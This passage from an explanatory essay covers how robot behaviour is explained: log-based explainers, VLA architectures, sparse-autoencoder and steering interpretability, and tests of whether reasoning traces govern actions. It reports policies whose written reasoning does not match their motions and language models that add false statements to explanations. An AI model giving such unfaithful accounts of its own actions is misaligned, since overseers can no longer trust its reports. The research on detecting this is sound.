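This correctly treats the two ingredients as equally important. But it gives 0.75 when both are available and 0.25 when only one is, which obscures the rule that the robot needs both. A user who hears that the robot chose the pizza because of the pineapple won't learn that the ham was just as necessary.

The recommender in HEXAR is a decision tree, so an engineer could read the exact rule from it. LIME is more useful for a module that nobody can read, but it is also harder to tell when LIME's simple formula misrepresents such a module.

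### Twenty situations in an apartment

To test HEXAR, Love and colleagues set up 20 situations in a studio apartment, 16 of which concerned modules other than the planner. In some, an obstacle blocked the robot's path, or a person refused to help. In others, nothing went wrong, but the user wanted to know, for example, why the robot moved at a certain speed. The researchers recorded each situation with three different requests, producing 60 runs, and asked three questions about each run, for a total of 180 questions.

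The evaluation compared HEXAR with two alternatives. In one, a single language model received all the logs and settings that HEXAR's explainers used. In the other, all five explainers answered every question, and a language model combined their answers. All three systems used the same language model, which was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers at once |
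|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with no false statement | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time to answer | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The single model had the robot's logs but still made false statements in more than a quarter of its answers. Access to the logs is evidently not enough to stop a language model from confabulating.

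When every explainer ran, their combined answer usually included the cause but often added something untrue. In one situation, the robot did not bring coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. HEXAR gave only this reason. The combined answer gave it too, but also said that the plan was wrong because it skipped the trip to the kitchen to pick up the coffee. The plan had no such mistake. A user who believed the combined answer might unplug the robot and then waste time rewording her request.

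The false addition came from the planner's explainer, which had no real fault to report. HEXAR avoided it because its selector identified the failure as a navigation failure and ran only the navigation explainer. Love and colleagues attribute most of the false statements in the combined answers to the planner's explainer. The 32 percent may therefore be due more to one unreliable explainer than to a general problem with combining explainers.

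HEXAR's advantage over the single model was also uneven. The single model was competitive on planning, navigation, speech and pizza, but had trouble with asking for help, where HEXAR used the causal method. Eight of the 20 situations involved that skill, so the gap would probably have been smaller in a test with fewer of them.

HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer for 179 of the 180 questions. In the remaining case, the plan had left out a trip to the living room, and the question was why the robot had not gone there. No skill had failed, so the choice of explainer depended on the question. It sounds like a question about navigation, and the language model sent it to the navigation explainer, which replied that it did not have enough information.

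These results come from one robot in one apartment. The researchers inserted the faulty plans by hand instead of waiting for the planner to make mistakes. Three of them judged the answers without knowing which system produced each one, and they disagreed on about 1 percent of the judgements. No users took part, so the test measured whether the explanations were accurate but not whether they helped anyone.

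### What never reaches the log

None of the 20 situations involved an object that the robot overlooked, and HEXAR had no explainer for object detection. If the coffee robot searches the counter, misses the mug and drives home, every skill may report that it finished normally. The selector would then have only the woman's question to guide its choice. If the detector never published its low scores, even an explainer for the detector could not distinguish a mug that was almost detected from one that was missed entirely.

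Love and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's existing records limit what their explainers can explain, and they suggest that builders may need to make modules log more. This partly supports the view that explainability has to be designed in from the start. A company might not have to change how its robot makes decisions, but it would have to change what the robot records about them.

An end-to-end policy is harder to explain because its logs may contain camera images, the instruction and the motor commands, but no object list, plan or status for each skill. HEXAR's selector would have no modules to choose from. A program like REFLECT could still report that the arm passed the mug without closing its gripper, but it could not explain why the policy moved the arm that way.

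An explainer that can run a robot's black-box policy, and not just read its logs, can find some of the reasons for the robot's behaviour by testing the policy on altered images, much as LIME tests a recommender on altered lists of ingredients. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* therefore goes a little too far in maintaining that these reasons are not accessible. For example, an engineer could recolour the black mug white in the recorded image and run the policy again. If the arm now reaches for the mug, the colour made a difference. But she has to think of testing colour, and the result would not show whether the policy had failed to register the black mug or had registered it as something else. To find that out, she would have to look inside the network.

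## Large learned policies read from within

Some researchers think engineers will have to look inside the network for most of what they want to explain. In their view, general competence comes from large policies that learn from huge and varied collections of data, and nobody could write down in advance everything such a policy picks up. That leaves builders two ways to make the robot transparent. They can train the policy to put part of its processing into words, or they can find ways to read its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. (These have nothing to do with the activation of a memory in ACT-R.)

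The case for this view rests largely on how such policies perform in unfamiliar places. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The researchers tested robots in three homes that were not in the training data, with instructions such as putting the dishes in the sink. The tasks took about two to five minutes, and the researchers report consistent success. The policy had no separate route planner and no collision checking. In mock homes, a version trained on data from 104 other locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

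Most of π0.5's training data would be useless to a robot with hand-written plans. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than a mobile robot doing housework, such as captioned pictures from the web or a different robot folding shirts in a laboratory. Leaving out the data from other robots reduced performance significantly, and leaving out the web data made the robot worse at following instructions about kinds of object it had never handled.

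A second argument is that robots with explicit rules or readable interfaces also depend on learned networks for tasks such as recognising a mug. If many failures begin in those networks, engineers need ways to read them however the rest of the robot is designed.

Neither argument shows that designers must abandon readable parts. Black and colleagues compared π0.5 with other learned policies and with versions in which a person or a language model chose the next step, but not with a robot that plans by written rules.

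### From camera images to joint positions

Suppose a robot running π0.5 is at the kitchen counter and has been given the instruction "bring the coffee". The policy first turns everything it receives into tokens, which are equal-length lists of numbers. Each small square of a camera image becomes one token, and so does each word or part of a word in the instruction. The robot's joint angles, gripper positions and speed go in as text.

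The tokens then pass through a transformer, a stack of layers that each revise the numbers in every token. Within each layer, attention can combine information from different tokens, such as a dark patch of the image and the word "coffee". A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. These intermediate numbers have no labels, unlike the list of objects that a detector outputs.

π0.5 uses the result to write a subtask, such as "pick up the mug". A smaller set of weights called the action expert then produces an action chunk, a short sequence of target positions for the arms, grippers and body, along with speeds for the wheels. Simple controllers track 50 of these targets a second. Meanwhile the cameras take new pictures, and the policy computes the next chunk.

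The action expert makes a chunk by starting from random numbers and correcting them in ten steps, a method called flow matching. In training, it receives mixtures of a demonstrated motion a and random noise ω:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the demonstrated motion. The expert learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the motion. Suppose the right target for one joint is 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the random starting value is −0.2. The difference is 0.8, so with perfect estimates each of the ten steps adds 0.08. The expert does this for all the joints and all the moments in the chunk together. It never lists several possible movements and chooses among them, so there are no rejected alternatives for an engineer to look up.

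The subtask is easier to read. Black and colleagues describe its place in the policy with a formula. If o is what the robot observes, g the instruction, s the subtask and a the motions, then

π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g)

The policy uses the second factor to choose a subtask from the observation and the instruction. It uses the first to choose motions from the observation and the subtask, without the instruction. If the policy wrote "go to the living room" while the gripper was still empty, an engineer would know that the errand had gone wrong by the time the policy chose the subtask. But the motions also depend directly on the images, so the subtask "pick up the mug" doesn't show which dark shape the arm is reaching for. It also doesn't explain why the robot is picking anything up.

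People supplied this vocabulary indirectly. Annotators labelled the subtasks in the robot recordings by hand, and expert users later talked a robot through chores one step at a time to provide better examples. In the mock homes, the full policy did best, ahead of a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. The second-best policy had learned from the labels but didn't write a subtask when it ran, so the labels were useful even without that step.

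Black and colleagues also note that π0.5 has a fairly short context and suggest that more memory would help with tasks that involve several rooms. If the woman on the sofa asks about an errand that ended four minutes ago, the robot will probably have to answer from images and subtasks that its builders arranged to save.

### A reasoning model and an action model

Other builders divide the work between two networks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, paired with a smaller VLA that moves the robot. The reasoning model handles dialogue with the user, makes a plan, searches the web if necessary, and detects when each step is finished. It sends instructions to the VLA in ordinary language.

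The report's example is a request to pack a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the reasoning model reads the travel itinerary and a weather forecast, and might then send the action model the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model divides this instruction into steps that each take a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can carry out these steps directly or first break them into smaller movements, such as closing the gripper.

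The action model writes these smaller steps as a reasoning trace and adds them to its input before it produces any motion. In one run, a humanoid robot packs objects into a bag. Each entry in its trace gives the next step, such as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, and then describes which way each arm moves, how the wrists turn, and whether a hand opens or closes. Once the robot has the ball, the next step changes to putting it in the bag. Later, a water bottle slips from the right hand and lands near the left one, and the next step changes to picking it up with the left hand.

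To test whether the trace helps, the Google DeepMind team ran the same action model with thinking on and off. They scored how far the robot got in tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, and report a "sizable improvement" with thinking on. They attribute this to the difficulty of going straight from a complicated instruction to joint movements. With thinking on, the model first turns the instruction into short descriptions of movements, which they consider mostly a language problem, and then turns those descriptions into motion, which they consider a simpler robotics problem.

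They also claim that the trace makes the robot more interpretable, because a person can read what it is about to do. The packing run illustrates this well, but it is one example and doesn't establish that the text reflects the process that produced the motion. A trace could improve the robot's performance and still leave out what caused a particular movement.

The pairing also lets engineers sort failures by cause. On a set of long tasks, the system failed 22 percent of the time. In 9 percent of cases the reasoning model made a wrong plan or gave a wrong instruction, in 4 percent the system ended a step too early or too late, and in another 9 percent the action model failed to carry out its step. When Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, did the planning instead, planning failures rose to 25.5 percent. If the coffee robot worked this way, an engineer could read the instruction sent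 to the action model and see whether it mentioned a mug.

Timing makes the records harder to use. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, models often take so long to judge whether a step has succeeded that the judgement is out of date when it arrives. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* describes how the next generation's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. That removes pauses, but an engineer then has to match each piece of reasoning to the right movement. The current version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, still combines a reasoning model with one that generates movement commands, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

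### The words inside a layer

A policy that writes nothing still has activations. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a way to read some of them as words. They start from the feed-forward layer, whose output for an input x is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₘ(x)wₘ

Each w is a value vector, a list of numbers fixed after training, and each f is a weight that the network computes for each input. Value vectors have the same length as the lists that the network converts into words at its final layer, so an engineer can apply that conversion to a value vector alone and see which words it makes more likely.

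The researchers compared π0, a predecessor of π0.5, with the vision-language model it was trained from. They took ten random value vectors from each layer of both models and looked for a common pattern in the 30 words or word fragments that each vector promotes most. They found such patterns about equally often in both models, so training on robot actions had evidently left much of the language model's organisation in place. For example, one vector in π0 promotes "tough", "strength" and "toughest", and another promotes given names such as Jorge and Alberto.

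Matching a value vector to a word doesn't show that the vector affects the robot's behavior. To test for an effect, Häon and colleagues choose a cluster of vectors with related words, fix their weights at a number α, and leave all other weights alone. For example, if a "slow" vector normally has a weight of 0.3 when the robot reaches for a mug, they might set it to 10 for the whole task. The policy then runs as usual, with no retraining.

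They first tried this in simulation with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on ten household tasks. "Fast" clusters produced 27.73 percent more gripper displacement on average than "slow" clusters, and up to 148.54 percent more in some settings. This compares the two clusters with each other, so it doesn't show how much either changed the unsteered robot's movement. The effect ranged from roughly nothing to large, depending on the number of vectors and the value of α. In a separate test with "up" clusters, vectors from the later half of the network had much more influence than those from the earlier half.

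The results on a physical robot were more mixed. The researchers used a version of π0 on a UR5, an industrial arm, and had to train the policy further on recordings from that arm before it could do the tasks. For one task, they recorded 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. Each demonstration lifted the penguin to one of three heights, but all had the same instruction. When the researchers raised the weights of six "low" vectors, the arm carried the penguin lower than under any other condition. Raising the weights of the six "high" vectors made little difference.

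Speed followed the same pattern: steering with "slow" had an effect, but steering with "fast" had hardly any. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal movements may already count as high and fast. Six random vectors had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction did less than steering. In the speed test, however, the arm carried out only the unsteered motions, while the researchers compared the motions that the steered policy would have made. They showed that steering slows the predicted motion at each step, but did not test whether a steered arm would finish the job.

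The cluster labels are also imprecise. Half the vectors in the "slow" cluster promote forms of the word "safe" instead, because the researchers searched for both words. Two of the six "low" vectors also promote "high". Häon and colleagues warn that one cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

### Separating what the numbers mix together

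The labels are rough partly because of superposition. A network represents far more things than a layer has numbers, so each number helps represent many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns from unlabeled recordings of activations.

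Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the quantity that such a network minimises in training. For an activation vector x, with x̂ as the reconstruction and αᵢ as the strength of feature i, it is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how much that matters.

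A layer with only two numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, and an engineer has found out what each one tracks:

| Direction | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | The arm is moving down |
| (0, 1) | There is a mug in the gripper |
| (0.6, 0.8) | The gripper is about to close |

The activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). It can be rebuilt by adding 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a total strength of 2.8, or by using only the third direction, with a strength of 2. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but training penalises total strength, so it favours the second. Someone who read the two numbers separately might conclude that the arm was moving down with a mug in its gripper. The sparse version indicates only that the gripper is about to close.

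An autoencoder can rebuild a policy's activations almost perfectly and still lose information the robot needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues tested for this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction while the policy was running. With π0.5 in simulation, the robot still succeeded in at least 95 percent of runs at every layer they tried. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68 percent to zero when they did this at one middle layer, although the autoencoder had captured 99.9 percent of the variation in the activations. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. An autoencoder's features are therefore a better guide to some policies than to others.

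### Features that change when something happens

A dictionary may contain thousands of features, and engineers need to know which are worth examining. With a language model, they can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A robot policy outputs motion rather than text, so Jin and colleagues compare features with events in the robot's behaviour.

Their program first reduces the gripper's path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. These points tend to fall where the robot does something new, such as grasping or letting go, and a typical run has between four and seven. The program then groups similar points from different runs of a task by what the camera showed, the state of the robot and how far the task had progressed. It keeps the groups that occur in at least half the runs and treats each one as an event. Finally, it scores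 every active feature by how sharply it changes around the event. For instance, a feature might spike at the moment of the grasp, or switch on when the gripper closes and stay on. The program defines the events without using the features, so the method does not guarantee a match between them.

On OpenVLA, ranking features by events identified ones that affected the robot's success. When Jin and colleagues switched off top-ranked features one at a time, success fell from 68 to 48.8 percent on average. Switching off features chosen because they were highly active throughout the task lowered success by only about 4 points, and switching off randomly chosen ones didn't lower it at all. The advantage did not carry over to π0.5. Switching off any single feature in its main network made little difference, while switching off almost any highly ranked feature in its action expert brought success close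 to zero, whether or not the ranking used events.

The method also misses anything that doesn't change the gripper's path. Jin and colleagues mention an object slipping, or the robot switching to a different object. An arm passing smoothly over a black mug would not produce an event either. A vision-language model can briefly describe each event, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the individual features remains unclear.

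### Naming what the policy represented

Ahmed and colleagues go further and name the features. They fix a list of concepts in advance, some about the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and some about the next movement, such as "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a concept if the concept is true almost every time the feature is on. The name must also pass this test on recordings that were not used to choose it.

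Ahmed and colleagues were partly responding to an earlier study by Aiden Swann and others, which concluded that most features in such policies respond only to particular scenes or episodes. They say that study averaged all the tokens of an image before looking for features, and that a person named each feature by watching the episodes in which it was on. Ahmed's team analyzed each token separately and found many features whose names still fit in new conditions, including, for OpenVLA, a task left out of the analysis.

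MIND monitors the named features while the robot works and raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern of successful runs. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99 percent of failures, with false alarms in 3 percent of successful runs. A monitor using all the raw activations caught 95 percent, with twice the false alarm rate. On a physical arm, the main version's performance was indistinguishable from chance. The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm.

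Because the alarm score is a weighted sum, MIND can also identify which concepts raised it. When a gripper closes short of a bowl, for example, an observer can't tell whether the policy estimated the bowl's position wrongly or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing was on while the feature for being near the bowl was still off, MIND reports an early decision to close.

A language model puts the result into a short note. If a concept's feature never came on, the model is allowed to write only that the policy did not represent that concept. For the coffee errand, it could write that the policy never represented a mug within reach, but not that there was no mug. This would help answer the question that recolouring the mug left open. If a mug feature was on while the arm moved past, the policy had registered the mug and the fault came later. If the feature was off, the evidence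 is weaker, because the policy may have represented the mug in a way that no named feature tracks.

So far the notes describe the record better than they diagnose the failure. They identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs, and in 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be scored. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to their list of concepts, which covers too few stages of a task. In the stove runs, features for holding the lid also activated briefly during attempts where the hand never grasped it.

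### Adding names and corrections later

Engineers must choose a concept bottleneck's vocabulary before training, but they can try to name an autoencoder's features afterwards. If a home robot keeps missing black mugs, they can label dark objects on dark surfaces in old recordings and check which features respond, even if nobody thought of that category when building the robot. The robot doesn't need a hand-written vocabulary to act, but the engineers still need words to describe what they find. Häon and colleagues took these words from the network's own vocabulary and then picked the clusters by hand. MIND cannot name a failure outside its list.

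Engineers can also change a policy's behaviour without retraining it. Jin and colleagues amplified single features in the action expert of π0.5 and made a simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher in one task and 7.2 in another, with no failures in 50 runs. One of the two features came from a random sample, though, so that result can't be credited to the ranking by events.

Choosing the right feature and strength is still largely trial and error. When Ahmed and colleagues held a π0.5 feature for movement in one direction at a high value, the share of steps in that direction fell from 36 to 6 percent. They attribute this to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions, and maintain that they labelled the feature correctly. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a small change in how strongly they suppressed a feature could turn normal success into collapse. On a physical robot, they used only a narrow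 range of strengths to protect the robot and the people near it. They told the robot's arm to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features changed how close the arm came to the chips they had named, but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

Height and speed are also easier to adjust than perception. An engineer could amplify a feature that responds to mugs and rerun the policy on the picture of the counter. If the arm then reached for the black mug, she would still have to check that it hadn't started reaching for shadows too.

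## Whether the readable part governs the action

An engineer who amplifies a feature and watches the robot's arm is testing whether the feature affects how the arm moves. She can run a similar test on any readable part of a robot, such as a rule, a plan or a sentence that the robot writes before it moves. The four views disagree about how often such a part would affect what the robot does. If it has no effect, a person who reads it may mistake it for the reason the robot acted, and try to correct the robot by changing it.

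### Change one thing and run it again

To test whether the readable part governs the action, an engineer changes the part's meaning in a particular way, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the robot's behaviour fits the new meaning. A change in behaviour is not enough, because scrambling the numbers inside a robot's network will usually change what it does, and that shows only that the robot needed those numbers intact.

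Suppose a home robot turned back from the kitchen, and its explanation cites a rule against carrying hot liquid while a child is in the hallway. An engineer can test this explanation by deleting the rule and rerunning the decision from the same stored beliefs. If the robot chooses to carry the coffee, the rule governed its choice. If it still turns back, the rule may have had no influence, or a second rule may have been enough on its own. To find out, she has to delete both rules.

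It is easier to test whether a plan governs what the robot does. If a behaviour tree sends the robot to the kitchen before the dining room, someone can swap the two branches. The robot will then go to the dining room first, because its program chooses each skill by going through the tree.

A reasoning trace comes with no such assurance. Suppose a VLA at the counter outputs "The counter is empty. Go back to the living room." An engineer replaces this with "There is a mug on the left. Pick it up," keeps the same camera image, and lets the policy continue. If the arm reaches to the left, the text at least partly controls the movement. If the robot drives to the door anyway, the action depended on something else, probably the image.

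An attached explainer's answers aren't meant to control the robot, so changing them would not change its actions. The engineer should instead test the record the explainer reads. If changing the planner's entry "no mug found" changes both the robot's action and the explanation, the explanation draws on information that affected the action. A language model that reads logs may still add false statements.

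### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Google DeepMind compared robot performance with thinking turned on and off, and the results suggested that writing a reasoning trace can improve it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning that helps in this way functional. They distinguish functional reasoning from faithful reasoning because learning to write about a scene might improve how a network represents it even if the robot's motions don't depend on the words.

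Their experiments are about driving. The policy receives a camera image and the car's state, and writes a trace in three stages. It describes the scene, justifies what the car should do, and picks two decisions from a fixed list, one about speed (such as "yield") and one about steering (such as "lane keeping"). It then outputs 24 waypoints for the next six seconds. In a strictly faithful policy, each stage depends only on the one before it. If o is the observation, z₁ the scene description, z₂ the justification, z₃ the decisions and a the waypoints, then

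π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Under this formula, if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the waypoints must follow a right turn. The image can't restore lane keeping, because it affects the waypoints only through the text.

Taken literally, the formula is too strict for a useful driving policy. The last factor omits the observation, so the policy would have to place its waypoints from the words "turn right" without seeing where the road bends. In practice, such policies use the image here too. A workable version of the test would let the image determine how the car turns, but not whether it turns.

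### Why consistency is not enough

Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train a policy directly on such interventions, so they check whether the parts of a trace agree with each other. They compare five pairs: the image with the scene description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decisions, the decisions with the waypoints, and the justification with the waypoints. If R is 1 for a pair that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't, a trace passes only if

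R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a) = 1

A policy can pass this check without being faithful. Suppose a home robot learned from demonstrations in which people usually left the counter after ten seconds, and it now does the same whatever is on the counter. When the counter happens to be empty, the robot writes "The counter is empty, so I will go back," and goes back. The sentence is true and matches the action, but it did not cause the robot to return. To discover this, the engineer would have to change the sentence and see whether the robot still goes back.

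The researchers also offer a proof that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, assuming a perfect judge of each pair. The proof is convincing for the later pairs. If the policy writes "yield" and the car speeds up, the word did not govern the speed in the way a reader would expect. The proof is less convincing for the first pair. A robot might overlook a black mug, write that the counter is empty, and go back for that reason. Its trace governs its action, but a judge who compared the sentence with the picture would still mark the pair as inconsistent. The check therefore counts some perception mistakes as failures of faithfulness.

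### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues examined whether better driving comes with better reasoning in Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA driving models that write their reasoning before they predict a path. They used 200 recorded scenes to compare a version from before reinforcement learning with one from after. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured how far each predicted path strayed from an expert driver's path.

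Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways position most reliably when it also improved the explanation. But the path often improved when neither explanation fitted the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the older explanation. The researchers call the link between the explanation and the path weak and inconclusive.

This is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't the causal test, because nobody changed a trace. A model might write "lane keeping" both before and after training but get better at keeping to the lane. Its path would improve while its explanation stayed the same, even if the decision had governed the path throughout.

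### Training with Pinocchio

The researchers then trained a policy to write more consistent traces. They built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that judges each of the five pairs. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled its training data, which came from 40,000 traces, some of them deliberately corrupted by the researchers. Four people labelled 100 of the traces, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 87 to 95 percent of the judgements, depending on the pair. Pinocchio was least accurate at judging whether the justification follows from the scene.

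During reinforcement learning, the driving policy received rewards for an accurate path and for pairs that Pinocchio classified as consistent. The researchers trained the policy on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The table compares it with the same policy before reinforcement learning and with versions trained with other rewards.

| Reward during training | All five pairs agree | Description fits image | Waypoints fit justification |
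|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's judgement | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The 4 and 18 percent gains that Foutter and colleagues report are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. Pinocchio most improved the agreement between words and waypoints, where a trace is most likely to mislead someone about what the car will do. But Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so some of the gain may come from the policy learning to match Gemini's judgements.

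Another version was trained with a reward from a procedure that substitutes different reasoning, which is closer to the causal test. Only 43.9 percent of its reasoning traces passed the consistency check, barely more than when the reward depended on the path alone. This figure does not show whether the reasoning governed the driving, because a trace can influence the path and still contain a false description.

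The most direct evidence comes from 66 scenes in which Gemini added a hazard to the image, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. Each hazard should have changed both the text and the path. In 7.6 percent of scenes (about five), the policy trained with Pinocchio responded suitably in both and its text explained the path. Alpamayo did so in 4.6 percent (about three). This is the reported 1.6-fold improvement.

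The separate scores for path and text are more informative. The Pinocchio policy's path responded suitably to the hazard in 31.8 percent of scenes (about 21), but its text did so in only 18.2 percent (about 12). So in at least nine scenes, the path suited the hazard and the text did not. In some of these, the path may have suited the hazard by chance, if the car was going to slow down anyway. In the rest, the hazard would have affected the path without going through the text.

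The policies also failed in the other direction. With a cyclist in the road, the policy trained only for an accurate path generated text that called for slowing down, but its waypoints had the car speed up. Alpamayo's text called for yielding, but its path had the car steer without slowing. In all these tests, the policies predicted paths from recorded or altered images without driving a car, so the results don't show how errors would build up on a real road.

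### Choosing the motion that fits the words

A robot arm's motions can also differ from the plan its policy writes. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that writes a plan to pick up a can of soup and then grasps the cream cheese. In one set of simulated tasks, the policy's written plans were always correct, and most of its failures came from motions that did not follow them.

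Their remedy is to check each motion before the robot makes it. After the policy writes the next step of its plan, it proposes ten sequences of movements. A simulator works out where each would lead, and a vision-language model compares the resulting picture with the text. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised the success rate on familiar tasks to between 94 and 97 percent. The gains reached 15 percent on tasks that combined known skills in new ways.

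Wu and colleagues call this match between text and outcome "faithfulness". A motion can match a plan that had no part in producing it, but checking for a match gives the plan some control over the action. If an engineer changed "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter", the vision-language model would reject motions it would otherwise have accepted, and the arm would do something else. With the check, the robot as a whole can pass the causal test even if its policy alone would fail.

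This works only if at least one of the ten proposals fits the plan. The vision-language model can also misjudge a picture, especially when something blocks the view. All the tests took place in simulation, where the program could predict each outcome by running the same simulator. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings good enough to predict whether a grasp will succeed. If the coffee robot writes that the counter is empty and it should go back, the check will make sure that it goes back but won't test whether the counter is empty.

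### Acting before the reasoning is finished

A cheaper experiment is to interrupt the trace. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, do this with a policy that writes several pieces of reasoning before each movement, including a plan, a subtask and a list of visible objects. They let it write the first i pieces, force it to act, and compare that action Aᵢ with the action A that it chooses after the full trace:

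AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The bars mean the sum of the differences between the two actions, ignoring signs. Suppose an action consists of three movements, and the full trace leads to (0.10, 0.00, −0.30). If the interrupted policy outputs (0.10, 0.05, −0.10), the score is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. A higher score means the action depends more on the missing text.

The score was notably low when the researchers cut all the reasoning, and the policy chose almost the same movements as it did with a complete trace. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they built the policy from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without writing anything. Their fastest version, which keeps moving while it updates its reasoning in the background, generally scored lower than the original. It cut the time per step in simulation from about five seconds to 0.7 seconds, but its text could describe a moment that had already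 passed.

If deleting text from the trace barely changes the action, the policy can act without that text, but it may still use the text when it is present. A large change is also ambiguous. The action may change because the deleted sentence named the target, or because the policy has rarely acted on an incomplete trace. Replacing "pick up the mug" with "pick up the kettle" would be a more informative test, because the robot should then reach for the kettle if the text governs its action.

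### One task's activations in another task

If text is an unreliable guide to the action, the activations might be a better one, since the network computes the robot's motions from them. But it is hard to tell what the activations represent. A feature that is active whenever the arm reaches for a mug may represent the mug or the place where the mug always stood during training.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, try to separate the two by replacing activations wholesale. They record a policy's activations H while it successfully performs task A. Then they give it a different task B in a different scene. At each time step t, they overwrite the activations in a chosen layer ℓ with the recorded ones:

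H(B, ℓ, t) ← H(A, ℓ, t)

If the recorded activations represent something like "pick up the cup", the robot should look for a cup in the new scene. If they represent a path, it should repeat the path from A, whatever is there now.

In simulation, π0.5 followed the path from A in 99.6 percent of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6 percent. Random numbers of the same overall size disrupted the robot but did not make it perform A, so the effect depended on the content of the activations. SmolVLA, a much smaller policy, followed the path from A in 52.1 percent of 720 episodes.

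These percentages depend on how the researchers score the robot's movements. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For each step, they subtract the movement's similarity to task B from its similarity to task A:

Δ = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

A positive Δ counts for A and a negative one for B. The main measure leaves out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. This hardly affects the result for π0.5, because only 0.3 percent of its steps were that close. It greatly changes the result for a policy called X-VLA, because most of its steps were near-ties. X-VLA's movements followed A in 99.8 percent of the remaining steps, but in only 39.5 percent of all steps.

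SmolVLA's score has no near-ties to exclude, but it is still hard to compare with π0.5's. The 52.1 percent is the average of 78.6 percent, when the researchers overwrote activations in the part of the network that generates motion, and 25.6 percent, when they did so in the part that processes images and language. Their method also replaced less of SmolVLA's activations because of how its software runs each layer. The gap between the two policies may therefore come partly from the experiment.

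### Where the block was, and where it is

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. The tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When the arm was instructed to do the toy task but given activations from the stacking task, it stacked the blocks in all 26 runs. With a stacking instruction and activations from the toy task, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it started toward the toy but failed to grasp it.

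They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there once, and let go. If another block was there, it picked up the wrong block. Without the recorded activations, the same policy reached the object in its new position.

The contents of those activations are therefore tied to a place rather than to an object that the arm can follow. But the result is weaker evidence about the policy's normal behaviour than it might seem. The researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert. By then the network has already used the image to work out a motion, and little computation remains. In a simulated check, they also gave the policy the same random starting numbers as in the recording, and it reproduced the recorded action exactly. An arm that repeats a recorded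 motion will miss an object that has moved, even if the policy located the object correctly when it first computed that motion.

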